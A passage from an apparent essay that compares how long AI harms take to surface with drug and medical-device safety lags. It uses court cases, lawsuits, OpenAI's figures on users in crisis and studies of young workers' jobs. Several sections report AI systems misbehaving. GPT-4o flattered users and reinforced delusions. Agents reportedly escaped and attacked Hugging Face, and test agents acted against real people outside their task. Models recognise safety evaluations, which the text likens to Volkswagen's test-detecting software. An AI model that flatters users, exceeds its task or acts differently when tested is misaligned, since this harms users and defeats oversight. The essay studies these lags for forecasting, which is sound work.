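AI companies can also act much faster than drug makers. They can switch users back to an older model or change the current model's instructions within hours, while a drug recall can require contacting patients and clearing pharmacy shelves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update within days. The technical part of time to action can therefore be close to zero, but the decision may still take months, as it did with rofecoxib, where the main delay came after the evidence was available.

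Quick fixes have two limits. A company can't recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. And if a company fixes a fault without announcing it, the public may never learn about the fault, much as some software updates to medical devices never enter the recall data.

### Proposals for drug-style monitoring

Gailmard and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harms from AI, modeled on the systems for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and other companies could report lesser problems voluntarily. Existing agencies would handle cases in their own fields, so a failure in an AI-enabled medical device would go to the FDA. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar split between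 mandatory and voluntary reporting, with reports required for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction.

The main reasons for starting with a short list are vague categories and overload. If 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users filed a report each week, there would be 80,000 reports a week, or about 4 million a year. That is roughly twice as many as the FDA receives about drugs. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 330 people working full time. AI models could sort many of the reports, but a model that grouped them badly could hide the pattern analysts were looking for.

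A short list of severe events leaves out the harms for which drug-style monitoring would be most useful. Companies, reporters and users are already likely to notice when an AI agent breaks into another company. They are much less likely to notice that heavy users of a chatbot are becoming depressed slightly more often than other people. Voluntary reports might not reveal this either, just as they did little to reveal the heart attacks from rofecoxib.

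Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. Gailmard and colleagues cite aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system are protected from some penalties. Such protection encourages candor, but if AI companies received too much of it, injured users could lose a way to get compensation and the public could lose the evidence that lawsuits uncover. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where sharing information is already normal and politically easier. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is realistic, but at first it would do little to speed up the discovery of psychological or social harms.

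Active surveillance would do more to uncover those harms, but it raises the hardest privacy problem. Researchers would need to match chatbot accounts with medical or death records, and chats can contain things that people have told nobody else. A trusted body could do the matching without seeing the chats. It would receive only each person's hours of use and model versions from the company, match them with health records, and publish only totals. This would be expensive, and companies would have to agree or a law would have to compel them.

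A cheaper version could enroll volunteers who consent to the link. Even with a million volunteers, detecting a 10% rise in suicide would take about 4.4 years, by the earlier calculation. More common outcomes, such as hospital visits for depression, would take less time to detect. But volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up.

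## Checking the estimates against AI harms already found

ChatGPT has been available for four years, and people have already found some of its harms. A forecaster can compare how long those discoveries took with the lags for drugs and devices. The comparison is rough because nobody has followed a full set of AI products from release the way Lasser and colleagues followed drugs. The cases below are ones that became well known.

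They also differ in how firmly the evidence ties the harm to the product. An allegation is a claim that no court or study has yet confirmed. An association means the harm is more common where people use the product, though something else may explain the pattern. A link is established when no other explanation is plausible.

| Harm | Product and release | First report | First systematic evidence | First action | Link to the product |
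|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in court filings | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 15 March 2023 (3.5 months) | January 2024 (13 months) | 22 June 2023 (7 months) | Established |
| Excessive flattery | GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 (3 days) | None before withdrawal | 27 April 2025 (3 days) | Established for the flattery, alleged for injuries |
| Sexualized images of real people | Grok image editing on X, late December 2025 | Within days | 22 January 2026 (about 4 weeks) | 9 January 2026 (about 2 weeks) | Established |
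| Suicide | Character.AI, September 2022 | October 2024 (25 months) | None | October 2024 (25 months) | Alleged |
| Suicide and self-harm | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | August 2025 (33 months) | 27 October 2025 (35 months), warning signs only | 29 September 2025 (34 months) | Alleged |
| Delusions | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 13 March 2025 (27 months) | 27 October 2025 (35 months), warning signs only | 4 August 2025 (32 months) | Alleged |
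| Fewer jobs for young workers | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | No clear date | August 2025 (33 months) | None comparable | Association, cause disputed |

The first reports are early public ones, and companies may have received complaints sooner. "First action" includes changes a company made to its own product, which are usually much milder than a boxed warning or a recall.

### Invented citations in court filings

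According to the court's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find those decisions. On 22 June the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The harm was discovered quickly because opposing lawyers routinely look up the cases cited in a brief. The cause was also clear, since the lawyer who had done the research admitted using ChatGPT and the cited decisions did not exist.

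Systematic evidence came later, when Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked several models specific questions about real federal cases for *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). The share of false answers ranged from 58% to 88%, depending on the model. The study did not measure how often lawyers included such errors in court filings.

On the day it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had said that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. The new discovery was that professionals would rely on those answers in court. The fine also penalized the users without changing the product, much as a medical board might discipline a doctor without changing a drug's label.

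### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, went wrong. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

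Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and tried the new model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and released the update anyway.

The experiment gave a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI thinks a similar problem arose in training when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal of good answers.

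The three-day lag applies only to this update. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o 11 months earlier, in May 2024, and staff had discussed its tendency toward sycophancy "for a while". Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic from the start, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If that is right, the rollback removed the worst version but returned users to one that was still harmful.

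### Image abuse and the Hugging Face hack

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to edit other people's photos with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users quickly began asking it to undress women in photographs. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and it added further restrictions the following week. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated on 22 January that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

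Grok posted many of the images publicly, in reply to the requests that produced them, so anyone could see the harm and its cause. This type of harm was already known. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that image generators had existed since about 2017 and that the AI Incident Database already held dozens of cases of sexual images made without consent. As with textured breast implants, the lag is short if measured from the release of the latest version, but several years if measured from the introduction of the technology.

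The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is not in the table because the models responsible were still in testing and had no release date. But it shows that a company can miss even a dramatic event in its own systems. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

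### Delusions and self-harm: the first warnings

Warnings came early. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. That August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases to report and based his warning on how realistic the conversations felt. It came nine months after ChatGPT's release and about 19 months before the first complaint about delusions in the table.

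The next prominent case involved Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. Character.AI announced new safety measures the same day. In November 2025, 38 months after opening to the public, it took the stronger step of ending open-ended chat for users under 18. The parties agreed to settle the suit in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

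### When cases accumulated

Reports of delusions among chatbot users became common in 2025. On 13 March a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT was reinforcing her son's delusions. The public learned of the complaint only in October, after *WIRED* obtained the commission's records. By then the press had found other cases independently. A *New York Times* article about users whom the chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

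The first prominent lawsuit over a suicide linked to ChatGPT, *Raine v. OpenAI*, followed in August 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died that April alleged that the chatbot had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. California's attorney general discussed the case with OpenAI's chief executive that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

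More suits came in batches. Two advocacy groups filed the seven November suits together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that one of the groups, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen cases with its partners before it added four more in October 2026. The filing dates are a poor guide to when the harms occurred, because lawyers collect cases and choose when to file them. Seven suits on one day do not by themselves show a sudden rise in harm.

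Chat logs can show what a chatbot told someone, which may be damning in some cases, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Cases of harm can't show whether chatbots also prevent some deaths.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI published the first numbers on 27 October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users cited in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025).

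| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

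The psychosis figure, like the suicide figure, could arise even if the chatbot had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. If the same is true of ChatGPT's users, the 0.07% would require only a fifth of them to show signs of the illness in a given week. The attachment figure does depend on the chatbot, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show how many attached users were harmed.

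### What OpenAI changed

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It added parental controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the Raine suit. On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

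OpenAI tested the update on more than a thousand difficult conversations in each area. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92%. For suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

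The low starting point for psychosis and mania fits the history of OpenAI's testing. Its standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but the company did not say it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies until October 2025. It may have been slow to notice delusions partly because, as with sycophancy in April, it did not routinely test for them.

The improvement is hard to judge from outside OpenAI. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the area, but they agreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Better answers should help, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer users came to harm.

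### Where the state lawsuits stand

By early December 2026, ten US states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida was the first, announcing its suit on 1 June, 42 months after ChatGPT's release (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings and deceiving the public. Florida prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

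Florida's civil case has so far been mostly about procedure. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Each state filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared the same lawyers and that long passages of the suits were identical, so the eight suits are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

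Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). California had sued the day before, but over the Hugging Face hack, so it isn't one of the ten.

OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that everything alleged in the October suits may have happened before that release. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended. In separate suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI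 Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept that argument, product liability law may not apply to chatbots.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused the harms in the state suits, and the suits may never settle that question. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise. A state could win by proving the deception without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death, and it could lose on legal grounds even if the chatbot had caused one. For forecasters, a controlled study or a regulator's finding would therefore be a better way to date the recognition of this harm than a verdict or settlement.

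### Lost jobs among young workers

AI has been in wide use for four years, and researchers still disagree about whether it has reduced employment among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in August 2025, used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. It found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap at 19%, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*.

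A 19% gap is measured relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in those occupations lost their jobs. The gap would be 19% if employment in the comparison group grew by 23% while young people's employment in exposed jobs stayed flat.

Other 2026 studies are less clear. In *Generative AI*, published in October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Both findings can be true because hiring changes headcount slowly. If permanent hires make up a tenth of a workforce each year, a 10% fall in those hires would lower headcount by only 1% after a year.

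Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market explains much of the decline. AI could still have had a smaller effect. For example, if hiring fell by 10% in jobs with little exposure and by 15% in exposed ones, AI could be responsible for the extra five percentage points.

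The cause is especially hard to isolate because ChatGPT appeared in the same year that central banks raised interest rates sharply, and technology companies soon began to reverse their pandemic hiring. Young programmers were exposed to all of these changes at once. The American gap looks real and seems to be growing, but the evidence that AI caused it is still only suggestive. Rejected job applications, like heart attacks in older patients on rofecoxib, are too common for anyone to trace a particular one to a single cause.

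### How the lags compare with medicine

Six of the seven rows have dates for both a first report and a first action. Their median time from release to first report is 14 months, compared with a median of 4 years for the withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. The median time from release to first action is 16 months, close to the 1.3 years that AI-enabled medical devices took to reach a recall.

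That match is probably a coincidence, because none of the six cases is near the median. The three faults that other people could see or check led to action within seven months. The three harms to users' mental health took 25 to 34 months. Cancer drugs with accelerated approval took a median of 26 months to reach their first safety action, which was often an ordinary label warning. Serious reactions took 32 months to be added to Japanese drug labels. So far, when the harm is hard to see and the action is mild, action has taken about as long for chatbots as for drugs.

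This is surprising, since ChatGPT had far more users than any of those drugs. If too few cases had been the main obstacle, its mental health harms should have been discovered much sooner. Poor reporting probably explains part of the delay, as the unseen complaint of March 2025 suggests.

But the lags may also be counted from too early a date. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. If the danger depends on that kind of use, or on GPT-4o in particular, few people were exposed to it in 2023. The first complaint about delusions came 27 months after ChatGPT's release but 10 months after GPT-4o's.

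AI companies made a first change within five months of the first report of a harm, while the median time from first report to withdrawal for drugs was 3 years. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a first change could be as minor as a reminder to take a break. Among the mental health cases, the closest match to a withdrawal is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors, which came 13 months after the first lawsuit.

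With so few cases, one choice of date can change the result. If a forecaster treats suicides linked to any chatbot as a single harm and dates the first report to the Belgian case, four months after ChatGPT's release, the median time to first report falls from 14 months to 3.5.

### Slow harms missing from the table

No harm dating from ChatGPT's release can yet have a lag longer than four years. If its harms followed the exponential pattern used earlier, with a true median of 6.9 years to discovery, people would have found a third of them by now, with a median lag of only 1.8 years. We therefore can't tell from the short lags in the table whether people have found nearly all of ChatGPT's harms or fewer than half.

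The table also favors newsworthy harms, as public incident databases do, because it includes only well-known cases. Some harms never appear as incidents. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. Only the row on young workers' jobs concerns a harm that nobody can see in a single case, and researchers found it by analyzing payroll records.

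Rare disasters can also come late. Goedecke notes in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* that the first railway accident with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive entered service, and the first such airline accident came 11 years after the first passenger flight. Two examples are not enough to estimate a typical lag, and far more people used ChatGPT in its first years than rode early trains. Still, a list of the known harms of railways made in 1829, four years after that first service, would have included no such accident.

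## Choosing which past cases fit which AI hazard

First reports of the AI harms found so far came between 3 days and 33 months after release. An average would describe few of them. Suppose a product has ten harms, six that take three months to find and four that take 20 years. The median lag is three months and the mean is about eight years, though none of the harms takes close to eight years to find. Four years after release, someone relying on the median would think all ten harms had been found, when four would take another 16 years to find.

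It works better to sort AI hazards by how they come to light and match each with past cases that came to light in the same way. In *We've Been Here Before*, a historical paper on governing new technologies, Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several past episodes for AI. They argue that none is a perfect analogy but that even the mismatches can be informative.

| How the hazard comes to light | AI example | Closest past cases | How long those took |
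|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate malfunction | A coding agent deletes the wrong files | Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices | Median 1.3 years to recall |
| Rare, distinctive injury | A delusion about the chatbot itself | Drugs withdrawn over side effects | Median 4 years to first report, 10 to withdrawal |
| Small rise in a common problem | Slightly more depression among heavy users | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | 5 years to withdrawal |
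| Slow, cumulative or society-wide damage | Loss of skills that people no longer practice | The pregnancy drug DES, leaded gasoline, asbestos | 24 years to a warning for DES, 50 to general US limits on leaded gasoline |
| Weakness waiting for an attacker | A security flaw in code that an AI agent wrote | Software vulnerabilities | About 4 years on average to a fix, before recent AI tools |

The same product can appear in several rows. A chatbot could reinforce one user's delusions about it while making many other heavy users slightly more depressed.

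Most recorded withdrawals of medical products belong in the second row. This is a problem for forecasters because AI has few signature injuries, meaning injuries that rarely occur without the product, such as the lymphoma that develops around breast implants. Depression, delusions and unemployment all existed long before chatbots, so they are harder to trace to AI. A chat log can sometimes help by tying one person's injury to the product.

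### Two harms that took decades

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic estrogen that the FDA approved in 1947 for preventing miscarriage. In 1953, a controlled trial in Chicago showed that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. The trial could not have detected the worst harm, which appeared in the patients' daughters about 20 years after birth.

In April 1971 the Boston gynecologist Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women with a type of vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant. None of the mothers of 32 women without the cancer had taken it. If the seven had been distributed at random among the 40 mothers, the chance of all seven being in the cancer group would have been about 1 in 2.3 million. The FDA advised against using DES in pregnancy that November, 24 years after approving it.

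Almost all of that lag was latency. Official action came seven months after Herbst's evidence was available, because eight cases of such a rare cancer were enough. DES also had much more common effects, which took longer to measure. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. Doctors had suspected fertility problems for decades, but infertility has many other causes, so the effect of DES was hard to isolate.

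Leaded gasoline went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. The first warning came in October 1924, when five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that slower effects might appear later. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that industry had raised lead in people far above natural levels. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked higher lead in children's teeth to lower IQ scores.

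| Event | Year | Years since first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery deaths | 1924 | 1.7 |
| Patterson's paper | 1965 | 42 |
| First US limits on lead across the gasoline supply | 1973 | 50 |
| Needleman's study | 1979 | 56 |
| US ban for road vehicles | 1996 | 73 |

Lead caused both the workers' deaths and the children's lower scores, but the two harms would belong in different rows of the first table. The deaths were dramatic and appeared within two years, but the committee's reassuring study of healthy adults did not help reveal the subtler harm to children. The date of action is also a poor guide to when people understood the danger, since regulators moved partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed.

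Companies can also know about a slow harm long before the public does. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay's closest AI parallel is a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. Each decision looks unremarkable, but the damage builds up over thousands of them. The essay describes the analogy as imperfect because a chemical stays the same, while small changes to an AI model can alter how safe it is.

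These lags show that a delay of 25 or 50 years is possible, but they are not typical. DES and leaded gasoline are famous partly because their harms took so long to discover. The harms of asbestos were also slow to emerge, because the cancer mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

### Software flaws, before and after AI bug-finding

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it. It may do no harm until somebody finds it, so how long discovery takes depends on who is searching and how well.

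Three well-known software flaws took between two and 25 years to become public. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, entered a public release in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Log4Shell, in a tool that many programs use to keep records, lasted from 2013 to 2021. Shellshock, in a program that runs commands on many servers, lasted from 1989 to 2014. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL. Their sample includes only flaws that somebody found, so the true average is probably longer.

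AI has changed the search for software vulnerabilities. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit them at a rate not seen before. *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026) describes this ability as unintended. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defense think tank MP-IDSA, reports that the model found previously undetected flaws across major operating systems. Anthropic said one of them, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

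A find like that makes the average lag longer, even though discovery has become faster. Suppose a program gains one easy bug and one hard bug every year. Testers take an average of one year to find an easy bug and 20 years to find a hard one. In the long run, the bugs they find will have an average age of 10.5 years. But at any moment about 20 hard bugs and one easy one are still hidden, and their average age is about 19 years if the waits follow an exponential distribution. If an AI model finds all 21 in a week, the average age of newly found bugs rises from 10.5 years to about 19. A forecaster who saw only the ages might think that discovery had slowed down.

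The four-year average is therefore out of date for any code that someone has searched with a strong model. Flaws in new code could be discovered within days. Those in old and neglected systems may remain for years, or be found and fixed in batches when somebody looks.

Faster discovery helps only if defenders fix the flaw before attackers use it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that defenders have usually done so. Automated bug-finding tools have outperformed unaided humans for years. Although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

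The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model gains a new ability to find security flaws, defenders with access to it may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. That is enough time to patch a web browser, but probably not enough to patch the old equipment in every hospital.

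### AI products keep changing and had no drug-style trial

An AI product can acquire a new fault at any update, so years without a problem are weaker evidence of safety than they are for a drug. If a company updates a product every month and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%, even after nine years without a problem.

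*Mythos Doesn't Hunt Bugs, It Hunts Decisions* (Kashyap, 2026) describes an example from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines and hospitals within hours. The company had been selling its security software for about a decade, so the lag was long if measured from the product's release but almost zero if measured from the update.

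The objection is strong for sudden malfunctions but weaker for faults that persist across versions. Heartbleed lasted through six updates to OpenSSL, and emotional dependence on chatbots could also outlast any one model.

Most AI products also reached the public without anything like the trials that new drugs go through. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe obvious failures that nobody caught in testing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to have them. Microsoft launched it on 7 February 2023 and limited the length of conversations ten days later.

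The failure in another of the essay's examples took longer to notice. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem.

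When a product is released without a trial, more of its harms remain to be found after release, and many of these are easy to find. Suppose a product has ten harms. Four appear within months, and the others take 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 years. If a trial catches the first four, the median lag for the rest is 5.5 years. Without the trial, the median for all ten is 2.5 years, even though the slow harms take just as long to find. Because drugs go through trials before release, their lags are probably too long for the typical AI harm, but they could still be about right for the slow ones. Medical devices that reached the market without clinical data are a closer match than drugs.

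### Harm from models that nobody has released

The medical record covers only products that exist. If the worst AI hazards depend on abilities that no current model has, data on today's chatbots won't show how long those hazards will take to find. A forecaster would first have to estimate when a model will have those abilities, and then how long people will take to notice the harm.

Some harms also occur before release. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that the models behind the July 2026 attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a model it used only internally, and calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

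The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about a month later, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging during development itself.

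A similar case in medicine is a London trial in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after their first dose of an experimental antibody, TGN1412. They became ill within hours, and the researchers were already watching them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part, and it had to tell OpenAI about the attack. For hazards of this kind, a forecaster should measure the time to discovery from when a company first runs the model with access to the internet or other real systems. That date is often secret, so the lag is hard to measure even afterward.

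### Attackers who adapt

Criminals change their methods when a company blocks them, whereas a drug's side effect stays the same after doctors learn to recognize it. The time it took to discover one form of misuse may therefore be little help in predicting how long the next will take. Criminals also try to hide, and they can start misusing a new technology immediately because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, they don't have to go through the slow process by which organizations adopt it.

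Even a complete record of conversations may not reveal misuse. In the Knight essay's example, a criminal gathers public information about an employee and asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, because only the criminal knows how the steps fit together. The essay concludes that the main defenses have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and staff training.

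Antibiotic resistance is one medical hazard that adapts. British doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin in 1959, and by 1961 researchers had reported bacteria that resisted it. Resistance is a better model for AI misuse than side effects are, because the useful figure is how long each defense lasts. For a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training), a forecaster could record how long each fix lasted before someone broke it. Human attackers can share a new method in minutes, so methicillin's two years would probably be far too long an estimate.

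### Models that recognize tests

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). If a model behaves well only during tests, the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes any good behavior in those tests harder to interpret, although the model may not have behaved differently as a result.

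A clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can often recognize the test. Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous tendency, and a test detects it 90% of the time with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has the tendency from 20% to 2.4%. But if dangerous models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test detects only 18% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 17%.

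Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful precedent for AI models that behave differently when they are tested. From 2008 the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. University researchers measured the exhaust on real roads and published high readings in 2014. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using the software in September 2015, seven years after the first sales. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the deception on purpose, whereas a model can learn during training to recognize tests, but the remedy in both cases is to measure ordinary use.

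This objection therefore weakens evidence from before release much more than it weakens the medical comparison, which is about harms people find after release. Harms that tests miss are left for people to discover in use. A model that also behaved well whenever it detected monitoring would be a harder problem, because ordinary use might then look safe too.

### When the first sign is a catastrophe

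Drug regulators can usually wait for cases to accumulate because the first case harms one person. If the first case of an AI hazard could kill thousands of people, cases may not accumulate gradually, and the median lag in discovering past harms would be useless as a warning.

A clean record is also weak evidence that AI is safe. ChatGPT has been available for four years. If some kind of catastrophe had the same chance of happening every year, four years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 53% a year. The actual risk is presumably much lower, but four years is too short to show that. The risk also changes as models become more capable.

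Near misses are the best reply to this objection. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported that OpenAI called the July attack a warning shot. An incident like that shows that a type of failure is possible before it has killed anyone. But some hazards may not produce a near miss first, and one near miss doesn't show how many more will come before a disaster.

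People can also recognize a danger before it hurts anyone. Chemists in Berlin first saw signs of nuclear fission in December 1938. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that, by the following September, scientists in at least five countries had recognized that fission might be used in a new kind of weapon and had begun talking to their governments. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because of harms they could imagine, and US guidelines followed in June 1976. In such cases, the time from first injury to recognition is negative. Similarly, people have already described in detail many of the AI catastrophes that researchers worry about, before any has happened. We don't know whether they will happen, and we can't find out from data on discovery times.

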